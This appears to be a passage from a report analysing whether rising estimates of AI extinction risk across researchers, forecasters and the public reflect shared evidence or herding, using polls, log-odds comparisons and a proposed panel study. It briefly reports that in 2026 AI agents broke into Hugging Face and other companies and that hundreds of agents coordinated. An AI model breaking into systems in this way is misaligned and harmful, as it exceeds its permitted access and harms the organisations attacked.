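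The organisation looked for this sort of embarrassment in its American poll of April 2023. It asked people what percentage of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people attribute to others the views they hesitate to admit. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could reflect mild self-censorship, but people may just overestimate how worried others are.

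News coverage doesn't change every poll answer. In November 2023, newspapers were again full of warnings about AI as the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, compared with 17% earlier that year. About half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

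In Britain in 2023, 64% of respondents wanted the government to have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. This result is harder to dismiss as mere awareness, because wanting a plan implies taking a threat somewhat seriously. But 62% also wanted a plan for meteorites, and wanting a plan requires nothing of the respondent.

### How 53% and 27% can both be accurate

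In YouGov's poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two polls used different samples and wording, so they don't show that the fear halved in under eight months. Pew's measure rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026.

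The polls reached different populations, since many adults aren't registered to vote, and asked about different events, since AI could destroy civilisation and leave survivors. But the main reason for the gap is probably that the polls differed in how high people had to put the risk before they answered "likely". This can make two accurate polls of the same people give different results. Suppose ten people put the risk at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If one poll offers "somewhat likely" and they choose it from 10% upwards, half of them will call the disaster likely. If another poll has no such mild option and they say "likely" only from 20% upwards, three in ten will.

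In a poll that Politico commissioned in September 2026, 17% of adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* put the total of all three groups in its headline. That total depends heavily on which answers are counted. It falls to 37% without the people who saw a moderate risk, and to 17% if only those who thought destruction almost certain are included.

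Deadlines matter as well, as two polls from April 2023 suggest.

| Poll | Date | Answers that count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI at least "somewhat likely" to end humanity, no deadline | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same, within 10 years | 9% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
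| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The Argument's poll also gives some idea of how firmly people hold these beliefs. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI among their two most important political issues. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Some may think extinction is centuries away, or that politicians can't prevent it. But many probably meant something much weaker by "likely" than a forecaster would.

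### After the summer of 2026

Several polls followed the AI agents' break-ins and the September warnings, but few of them repeated an earlier question. The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, which asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed from March. The university's poll had already reported growing pessimism on this question in March, so the events of the summer did not cause it. However, an AI agent breaking into a technology company gives most people little reason to change their minds about how AI will affect their own daily lives.

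The same September poll, by Quinnipiac, found 73% concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov's result in June 2025 was 30 points lower, but YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, which is harder to agree with. The gap therefore doesn't measure a rise in concern, and Quinnipiac gave no earlier result for its own question.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their rise alone would add nearly five points to the national share. Because the comparison runs from 2023 to 2026, it can't show how much of the change followed the summer's events.

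Shared evidence should have moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, as it usually did in Coppock's experiments. They may have read different news or interpreted it differently, and they may also have followed their own politicians. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Democrats have also become more hostile to AI in ways unrelated to extinction. About two-thirds were highly concerned about its effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. A general dislike of AI could raise concern about every danger a pollster mentions.

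The size of the political split varies by poll. Politico's poll found that 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in mid-September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But views didn't closely follow party in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which was based on a YouGov poll from the same week.

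Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about human misuse and 33% about autonomous agents. Agents acting on their own had not become the public's main fear, even after the summer's incidents. Support for a pause had not clearly grown either. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted to continue. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it.

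In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported that worry rose after the warnings. It covered AI's impact in general, so it adds little about extinction.

Nearly all the repeated polls are cross-sections, which survey a new sample each time. Apart from LEAP's public sample, one panel could show whether individual Americans changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, and had interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March. The later interviews ended before most of the summer's news, so the center has a baseline if it asks the same people the same questions again.

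## How separate the four groups are

The four groups are only partly separate. Some people belong to more than one, a few famous scientists influence several, and many people in all four read about the same warnings. One group could therefore have taken its estimate from another, though these connections don't show that it did. When two groups raise their estimates together, the shared rise is stronger evidence if neither could easily have copied the other.

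### People who belong to more than one group

About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament report, as quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The 42% includes experts on nuclear weapons and disease, so the share among the 30 AI experts may have been higher or lower. Attendance is also a loose measure of involvement in the movement, since it counts people who went once out of curiosity and misses people who read the movement's forum every day but never went to a meetup.

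Nine percent of 88 superforecasters is about eight people. Even if those eight had given the highest estimates, leaving them out would have moved the median only four places down the ranked list of estimates. Shared membership therefore had little effect on the superforecasters' median in 2022, but it could have had a large effect on the experts' median.

LEAP's expert group overlaps more with the safety field. Of its 119 policy experts, 75 work for 17 organisations that Murphy and colleagues name. At least three of these are closely tied to AI safety: the research centre GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. GovAI's listed affiliates include the head of research at SaferAI, the research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and the head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy,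 which funds work on AI risk. Another affiliate is research director at the Institute for Law & AI, which is also on LEAP's list. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* (2025) lists a research manager from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and a summer fellow from GovAI.

Other organisations on the list, such as AI Now and Data & Society, are better known for studying harms that AI already causes. But some of LEAP's experts are also AI safety researchers, so the two groups aren't separate.

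Murphy and colleagues also invited 172 people to join the panel because earlier invitees had recommended them, and people tend to recommend those they know. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% were labelled as having ties to effective altruism. This probably overstates the overlap, because the label covers anyone whose employer has ever had funding ties to the movement. The researchers chose broad criteria to get an upper limit.

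The panel also overlaps with the ML researchers. Of its 76 computer scientists, 23 had written top-rated papers at NeurIPS or ICLR, two of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys. Some of them may have answered both surveys, though 23 people would hardly affect a survey with well over a thousand respondents.

A few skilled forecasters work on AI safety. A commenter on the tournament announcement cited Peter Wildeford and the forecasting team Samotsvety as having strong records and higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, works at the AI Futures Project, which is directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent voice on AI risk. This overlap may arise because good forecasters become worried when they study AI closely, or because people already worried about AI take up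 forecasting. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that community ties made it hard to interpret.

### Who signed the May 2023 statement

The extinction statement of May 2023 linked the groups more publicly than any survey did. According to CNN (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, first proposed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by the ML researcher Dan Hendrycks, published it with more than 350 signatures. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) emphasised that the signatories included philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists as well as AI researchers.

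The signatories were a small part of the ML field. AI Impacts invited roughly 18,500 researchers to its survey that autumn, so the first 350 signatories would have made up less than 2% of them even if all had been invited. The labels on the list do little to separate researchers from executives. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, under "AI Scientists", next to university professors. Sam Altman of OpenAI appears under "Other Notable Figures".

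Altman had not signed the March letter and had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement, at 22 words, was hardly more nuanced. Its vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. It gave no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 80% could both sign.

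Some signatories held extreme views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hendrycks as saying in 2023 that the risk was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds had risen at least sixteenfold, far more than the median odds in any group. Kokotajlo, who also signed, said 70% and called people below about 20% "very unreasonable". A researcher who privately thinks the risk is 5% may keep quiet if colleagues talk like that. But the book argues that AI will kill everyone, and quotations selected to support it can't show what the typical signatory believed.

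The organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that people would know what others thought and know that others knew it too. This could make worried researchers more willing to give honest estimates, or persuade undecided ones to copy the signatories. Either effect would raise survey estimates of the risk without any new evidence about AI.

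### Hinton, Bengio and the ML researchers

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did more than other signatories to connect the safety field with mainstream machine learning. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made modern AI possible. Hinton's view, at least, did not come from the statement, because he had already said in a television interview in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

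Bengio now belongs to both the machine learning and safety groups. The UN's *Panel Members* describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist and as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same award and then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted. An ML researcher inclined to defer to famous colleagues could therefore find one on either side.

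ML researchers don't seem to have followed Hinton and Bengio in large numbers. In AI Impacts' next survey, five months after the statement, the median risk estimate was unchanged, and the share of researchers who saw a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome had fallen. If many had deferred to the signatories, the estimates should have risen. However, that share might have fallen further without the statement, since researchers also had a year's experience of ChatGPT by then.

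Hinton's estimates show how one person's figure can include other people's opinions. He said in 2024 that he really thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10 to 20% was plausible once he took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. Moving from 50% to 15%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the log odds by 1.7, more than twice the later rise in the ML researchers' median. Listening to informed colleagues is sensible, but anyone who averages Hinton's public figure with his colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues twice.

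### What forecasters and the public read

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament saw earlier estimates as well as their teammates' arguments. One reader of the tournament report found seven such estimates in the background material on AI: 5% four times, 10% once, 0.05% once, and a range from zero to 10%. The reader suspected that the experts stayed close to the familiar 5%. A participant suspected that many people treated 10% as the extreme view and hesitated to go above it.

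Another participant remembered that about an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. If the method is biased, everyone who uses it makes a similar mistake, even with their own numbers. Yet the superforecasters' median for extinction was below 1%, so seeing 5% four times didn't bring most of them close to that figure.

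The public gets much less detail. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement, and AP named two of them, Altman and Hinton, at the start of its report. IT Brew's headline was about chief executives, and DW's headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, was similar. Readers of all three could easily have thought that several sources had given the same warning, when all three reports were about one document.

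Something similar happened on a larger scale after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction. They saw figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, which they could now repeat to a pollster.

Showing that people saw such messages is easier than showing that the messages changed their views. In a small experiment in April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group read only the question, a second also read that technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and a third read about both support and opposition. Support was 58% in the first group, 61% in the second and 60% in the third. If the poll had about 1,000 respondents split equally, a three-point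 difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment tested support for a policy rather than belief in a danger, and many respondents had probably already heard of the letter. Still, it gives no sign that a list of famous names moves public opinion much, which fits Coppock's finding that a single message usually has a small effect. The experiment can't rule out a larger effect from months of coverage, which may be part of why more Britons in 2023 picked AI as a likely cause of extinction.

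### The six pairs, from most to least connected

No study has measured all the links between these groups on one scale, so the ranking below is a judgement. It is based on how many people belong to both groups in a pair, how directly each group sees the other's estimates, and how much the two groups hear from the same people.

| Rank | Pair | Strongest links | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
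| 1 | AI safety researchers and ML researchers | Shared conferences and employers, and people such as Bengio who belong to both | Most ML researchers don't work on safety, and many don't know its basic ideas |
| 2 | AI safety researchers and superforecasters | Joint debates, and forecasters who work on safety | Long debates changed few minds |
| 3 | ML researchers and superforecasters | Superforecasters read survey results and share a panel with computer scientists | Few people are known to belong to both |
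| 4 | AI safety researchers and the public | News and social media posts about warnings | Contact is almost entirely one-way, and most people see only headlines |
| 5 | ML researchers and the public | Hinton's fame, and press reports of the 5% and 10% medians | Ordinary ML researchers seldom appear in the news |
| 6 | Superforecasters and the public | The same general news | Few people hear what superforecasters think about AI |

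The first and last places in the ranking are fairly certain, but the third and fourth could be swapped. There are few superforecasters, and those in the tournaments read ML researchers' estimates closely. The public reads little about AI safety, but Coxon's post alone reached more people than any forecasting report. Safety researchers were rarely in the news before 2023, so their link with the public would have been much weaker then.

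Contact also matters less if people don't trust what they hear. The superforecasters in the tournaments had more direct contact with worried experts than almost anyone else, and hardly changed their estimates. A member of the public who has seen one headline may be easier to influence.

By this ranking, agreement between superforecasters and the public should be the most informative, because these two groups have the fewest chances to copy each other. But the public's numerical estimates are very unreliable, as Karger's survey with two answer formats showed. ML researchers and superforecasters are a more useful pair, because most members of each group have little contact with the other and are used to working with numbers.

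### Why two groups may count as little more than one

Groups don't have to copy each other to make the same mistake. Suppose ML researchers and superforecasters each estimate how far the events since 2022 should raise the log odds of an AI catastrophe. The two estimates are equally good, and each has an error with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared error. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of the two estimates has an error variance of 1/2. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger:

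variance of the average = (1 + 1 + 2*r*) / 4 = (1 + *r*) / 2

The average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of 1/*n*. Setting this equal to (1 + *r*) / 2 shows how many independent estimates the two groups are worth:

effective number = 2 / (1 + *r*)

Two groups with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much evidence as 2 / 1.6, or 1.25, independent groups, so the second group adds only a quarter of what an independent group would. For four groups in which every pair has the same correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent groups is 4 / (1 + 3*r*).

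| Correlation between errors | Two groups are worth | Four groups are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

At a correlation of 0.6 between groups, the third and fourth groups together add the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent group. Even a hundred more groups with the same correlation could not bring the total above the equivalent of 1.67 independent groups.

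The correlation in the formula is between the groups' errors, not between their estimates. If two groups correctly interpret the same evidence, their estimates will move together, but that doesn't make their errors correlated. Errors become correlated when, for example, both groups believe the same exaggerated news story or use the same flawed method. The effective number applies only to the groups' interpretations, since the evidence they share counts once.

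Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in estimates of AI catastrophe, and nobody can measure it directly while the true risk is unknown. The short-run forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute checked suggest that it is above zero, because superforecasters and experts both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. But these forecasts cover too few separate developments to give a reliable value for *r*, and errors in estimates of catastrophe may be more or less alike than errors in short-run forecasts.

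Some shared errors affect changes in estimates less than the estimates themselves. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so a person's general optimism or pessimism probably affects all of their answers. If that outlook stays the same, its effect largely cancels out when an earlier estimate is subtracted from a later one. A new mistake that several groups make at once, such as misreading the same report about an AI agent, does not cancel out.

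## The four groups' movements side by side

The table sorts the groups' movements into three periods: the year after ChatGPT's release, the year after that, and mid-2025 to late 2026. "Up" means a higher estimate of risk or impact, more concern, or an earlier date for advanced AI, and "down" means the reverse.

| Group | Late 2022 to late 2023 | Late 2023 to end 2024 | Mid-2025 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
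| AI safety researchers | Down (risk, 11 people over eight weeks) | Risk not measured; up (dates, about a dozen people) | Risk not measured; down, then up (dates, about a dozen people) |
| ML researchers | Flat (risk); up (dates) | Up (risk); up (dates) | Not measured |
| Superforecasters | Flat (risk, 11 people over eight weeks) | Not measured | Up (impact) |
| Public | Up (concern) | Down or flat, depending on the poll (concern) | Up slightly (impact); flat (concern) |

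Several cells are based on very few people. The first-period entries for safety researchers and superforecasters come from the 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and two of its eleven sceptics weren't superforecasters. The dozen people who published successive estimates of when advanced AI will arrive include forecasters who don't work on safety.

One-off surveys can't fill the gaps. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the AI researchers in the Cybernews survey of October 2026 thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, but Cybernews had no earlier answers to show whether researchers had moved towards earlier dates. The periods also leave out the first half of 2025, when the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 36% or 37% to 43% in YouGov's polling.

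The first column has risk estimates from three groups, more than any other column, and none of the three groups' estimates rose. Only the public's concern clearly went up in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction.

### The shifts in log odds

Calculating a shift in log odds requires two numerical estimates of the same event. ML researchers' answers meet this requirement because AI Impacts kept almost all of its questions identical from one survey to the next. The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also meet it, but safety researchers' other estimates don't, because each survey covered a different event.

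Superforecasters' estimates from 2022 and spring 2026, almost four years apart, can be compared because the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel defined AI catastrophe in nearly the same way. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the 2026 median estimates from the panel's superforecasters as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100.

| Group and event | Medians | Odds multiplied by | Change in log odds | Same people? |
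|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML researchers, extinction or disempowerment, 2022 to 2023 | 5% to 5% | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| ML researchers, the same, 2023 to December 2024 | 5% to 10% | 2.1 | +0.75 | No |
| Concerned participants, existential catastrophe, spring 2023 | 25% to 20% | 0.75 | −0.29 | Yes |
| Sceptics, the same, spring 2023 | 0.10% to 0.12% | 1.2 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100, 2022 to 2026 | 2.13% to 2.4% | 1.1 | +0.12 | Unknown |
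| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2050, 2022 to 2026 | 0.73% to 0.88% | 1.2 | +0.19 | Unknown |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2030, 2022 to 2026 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 | +2.30 | Unknown |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 hardly changed. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though almost half of the forecast period had already passed without a catastrophe. If both deadlines mean the end of 2030, the estimated risk per remaining year rose about eighteenfold. These figures suggest that superforecasters now think a catastrophe could come much sooner, but not that one is much more likely this century.

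The 2026 figures should be treated cautiously because they come from a new panel that may or may not include some of the tournament's forecasters. Very small probabilities are also unreliable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the 2022 estimate for 2030 as one in ten thousand, but people who mean "almost impossible" could easily write either that or one in a thousand.

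The ML researchers' 0.75 also calls for caution, because so many of them give round numbers. The smaller rises in their mean and in their share of high answers are consistent with a general shift of about 0.22.

### Why poll percentages can't be converted

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. This rise can't be meaningfully compared with the ML researchers' rise from 5% to 10%, even in log odds (0.57 and 0.75), because Pew's percentages are shares of people, while the researchers' are probabilities of an event.

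The share of people who say they are concerned can jump after weak evidence and stay the same after much stronger evidence. Suppose people call themselves concerned when they put the risk at 10% or more. In one invented town, seven people out of ten say 9% and three say 20%. In another, seven say 1% and three say 20%. A pollster would find 30% concerned in both. If weak evidence then multiplies everyone's odds in the first town by 1.2, the seven rise from 9% to 10.6%, and the pollster finds 100% concerned. If much stronger evidence triples everyone's odds in the second town, the seven rise from 1% to 2.9%, and the pollster still finds 30%.

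To calculate the shift in probabilities, the pollster would have to know everyone's estimate and where each person draws the line between concerned and unconcerned. The polls can therefore show the direction and rough timing of the public's movements, but not their size. The same problem applies to the share of ML researchers who gave 10% or more, and LEAP's ten-level impact scale can't be converted to log odds.

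### What the signs indicate

All three LEAP groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that they were responding to shared evidence. The movements on risk don't support the same explanation. ML researchers' median risk estimate rose in 2024 while public concern fell or stayed level, and no two groups' estimates of catastrophic risk clearly rose together in any period. However, being concerned about AI is different from estimating its risk, so the difference in 2024 doesn't prove that the groups drew opposite conclusions from the same news.

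In the first survey after ChatGPT, ML researchers brought forward their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by twelve years, as one would expect if they had learned something from the new models. But their median risk estimate stayed flat during the period of the famous releases and open letters, and rose in the next period, which had no public event as prominent. Researchers may have needed a year to think through what the models implied. The rise may also have come from changes in who replied.

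The September 2026 warnings look more like people following each other, at least in deciding when to speak. OpenAI disclosed in late July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The leader of a safety team at Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade only in September, and Insider.gr describes it as a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. In the headline of Chivers's report, AI pioneers "reaffirm" Coxon's warning, but people can reaffirm a warning without changing their estimates. New evidence also came out between July and September, when other companies disclosed similar incidents and OpenAI and the testing organisation METR described how hundreds of agents had coordinated. No one surveyed safety researchers in that period, so we can't tell from the timing whether their estimates changed or why.

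The sizes of the shifts don't help distinguish between the explanations either. ML researchers' median moved six times as far in fourteen months as superforecasters' did in almost four years (0.75 against 0.12 in log odds). But the estimate that uses more of the ML researchers' answers moved less than twice as far (0.22 against 0.12), and the two groups were estimating different events. All these shifts are small. A single incident that everyone considered three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't would have raised log odds by 1.10. If the superforecasters' figures for 2100 are a fair guide, they saw very little evidence of long-run danger in everything that happened between late 2022 and June 2026, though they answered before the summer's break-ins.

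Superforecasters, the more surprised group, moved twice as far as experts. This weakly supports the idea that the groups were responding to shared evidence on AI's impact, but the difference could be due to chance, and the public's small movement fits this explanation only if most people saw little of that evidence.

Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong, yet their estimate of long-run risk, up to 2100, barely rose afterwards. Insider.gr reports that forecasters' estimates of catastrophe roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which suggests that they link faster progress to greater danger. Doubling 2.4% would be a rise of about 0.7 in log odds, and the change since 2022 was about a sixth of that. Perhaps the superforecasters of 2026 still doubted that progress would be rapid enough to raise the risk much, or thought that society had become better prepared.

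The spread of answers within a group is the hardest sign to check, because most publications report it for only one date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of ML researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70% in 2023. That range rules out complete agreement, but the spread could still have narrowed somewhat since 2022.

In the same study, newer language models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher. The standard deviation of the estimates (a measure of their typical distance from the average) was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. The study suggests that newer models may agree more because they share more training data, including published estimates.

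LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also come to give similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, experts gave on average a 35% chance to AI becoming a technology of the century and 24% to the level above it, while superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. Either shared evidence or copying could produce this agreement between the groups. Comparing the spread of individual answers within each group in 2025 and 2026 would be more useful, because copying a published average would have narrowed it.

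### Forecast dates that moved later and then earlier

Forecasts on the site Metaculus show that estimates can move a long way without new evidence of danger and without copying. Metaculus users aren't one of the four groups, though some superforecasters and safety researchers take part. Since Anthony (2020) posted the question, users have been predicting when "weakly general" AI will arrive. They also predict the date of a more demanding milestone, the first general AI system. The table gives the median dates.

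| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | — |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus users' date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later. AI improved quickly over that year, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact from it, so the delay looks odd under either explanation. Metaculus users' date for the more demanding milestone moved slightly earlier from October on, so the delay doesn't reflect general pessimism among them about AI's progress.

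Most of the delay could have come from time passing without such a system appearing. In August 2025, the forecast in Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival before 9 January 2026 and a 25% chance of arrival after 5 June 2030. Someone who held that view and learned only that no such system had appeared by 9 January would have to drop the first quarter of the forecast. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so their new median would be the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance of arrival. That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. Metaculus's median had reached June 2028 by June 2026, so forecasters may have done little more than rule out the dates that had passed.

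The delay reversed between July and October 2026, when Metaculus users moved their forecast for weakly general AI almost a year earlier and their forecast for the first general AI system about two years earlier. These months included the disclosure of the break-ins, the September warnings and the release of OpenAI's Astra, a model that the company's president hinted might begin the age of AGI. Forecasts three months apart can't show whether users were responding to new evidence about AI's abilities, such as from trying Astra, or to other people's opinions, such as the president's hint.

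Earlier forecast dates for AGI also don't necessarily mean more worry about it. On the same October list, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

### How each explanation answers the other

The case for shared evidence rests mainly on LEAP's third-period cells for superforecasters and the public, and both of the ML researchers' cells for dates. The evidence from superforecasters is particularly persuasive because months of argument with worried experts in 2022 had hardly changed their views, and on some new questions in 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did.

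Someone who suspects herding could object that none of these cells measures risk. The groups could agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree about whether it could kill a tenth of humanity, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's effects. Copying could also explain the superforecasters' rise on the repeated impact question, though not their answers to the new questions.

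The case for herding depends on how the public moved in the first two periods and how safety researchers moved in the third. Public concern jumped when open letters and alarming headlines were common, then stopped rising while AI kept improving. If people had been judging the technology itself, their concern should have risen with each year's progress. In September 2026, several safety researchers warned the public within days of each other.

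The public's single jump could also reflect shared evidence, because ChatGPT arrived only once and was the first AI system many people had knowingly used. People who noticed that advance and few later ones would be expected to raise their estimates once. Defenders of shared evidence can also point to the ML researchers' first cell, where the risk median stayed flat despite warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Defenders of herding could reply that ML researchers had famous colleagues on both sides, but their theory would then fit almost any result.

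For safety researchers, the herding case has hardly any data, because the group has no comparable risk estimates from the second or third period.

The ML researchers' median stayed flat in 2023, which is a problem for both explanations. It should have risen if the new models were evidence of danger, or if researchers followed the people who signed the statement. Grace and colleagues found ML researchers expecting HLMI much sooner, so they probably saw the models as evidence of fast AI progress rather than of danger.

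Shared evidence explains the pattern in the groups' estimates of AI's impact and arrival better than herding does. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe haven't visibly moved together.

### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would ask all four groups the same question about catastrophe, survey the same people just before and just after a major event, and record what each person had read. Each of these conditions would fix a problem in the existing surveys.

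The question needs a fixed definition and answer format. Respondents should write their own number, because ranges can hide large movements. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used ranges such as 40–60%, so someone could go from 40% to 60% without changing their answer. That is a rise of 0.81 in log odds, larger than the rise when the ML median doubled. The form should also ask people who answer 0% for the smallest number they would accept, since a probability of zero has no log odds.

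Surveying the same people twice takes far fewer participants than drawing a new sample each time. Among ML researchers, the odds given at the 75th percentile are 33 times those at the 25th, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log odds if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.25 in log odds with two separate samples, a surveyor would need about 1,700 people each time, more than answered AI Impacts' latest survey. If individual changes in log odds have a standard deviation of 1, a panel could detect the same shift with about 125 people. LEAP has only about 60 superforecasters, so on the same assumption it could detect a shift of 0.36 with the same 80% chance, but not one of 0.25.

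The panel has to be running before the next major event, because nobody knows when that will come. The organisers could divide each group into three random parts and question one part each month, in turn. When an event happened, a third of the participants would have given an estimate within the past month or so. Those people should answer twice more, once within days of the event and again after well-known people had reacted to it. In 2026, the follow-ups would have fallen in early August, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and in late September, after the resignation and the warnings.

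| If the cause is | Early August | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Estimates rise in every group that follows the incident, including among people who haven't seen anyone else's estimate | Little further change, unless new facts have come out |
| Following colleagues | Little change | Estimates rise mainly among people who have read their colleagues' estimates |
| Following famous voices | Little change | Estimates rise in every group, mainly among people who saw the warnings |

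The record of what people read should separate reports about the incident from other people's opinions of it. Worried people probably seek out alarming opinions, so even a perfect record couldn't show whether those opinions affected their estimates. The organisers could send a random half of each group a factual account of the incident, and the other half the same account with a list of prominent people's estimates. Any difference between the halves would measure the effect of the list.

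Before the event, participants should also say how likely such an incident would be if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and how likely it would be if AI is not. The ratio of the two answers is that person's likelihood ratio. Someone who said 60% and 20% should raise their log odds by 1.10 after the incident. If their log odds don't move in August and then rise by 1.10 in September, the incident alone probably didn't persuade them.

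LEAP is the closest existing project, and it has estimates of the risk of catastrophe from just before the summer of 2026. It would need to recruit enough safety researchers to report their estimates separately, and to repeat the question soon after the next event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a smaller AI-driven disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) suits such a test because experts and superforecasters gave the disaster similar odds. If it happens, and the two groups agree about how such an event relates to catastrophe, their log odds of catastrophe should rise by about the same amount. The public thought the disaster only about half as likely, so members of the public who understand what happened should raise their log odds more.
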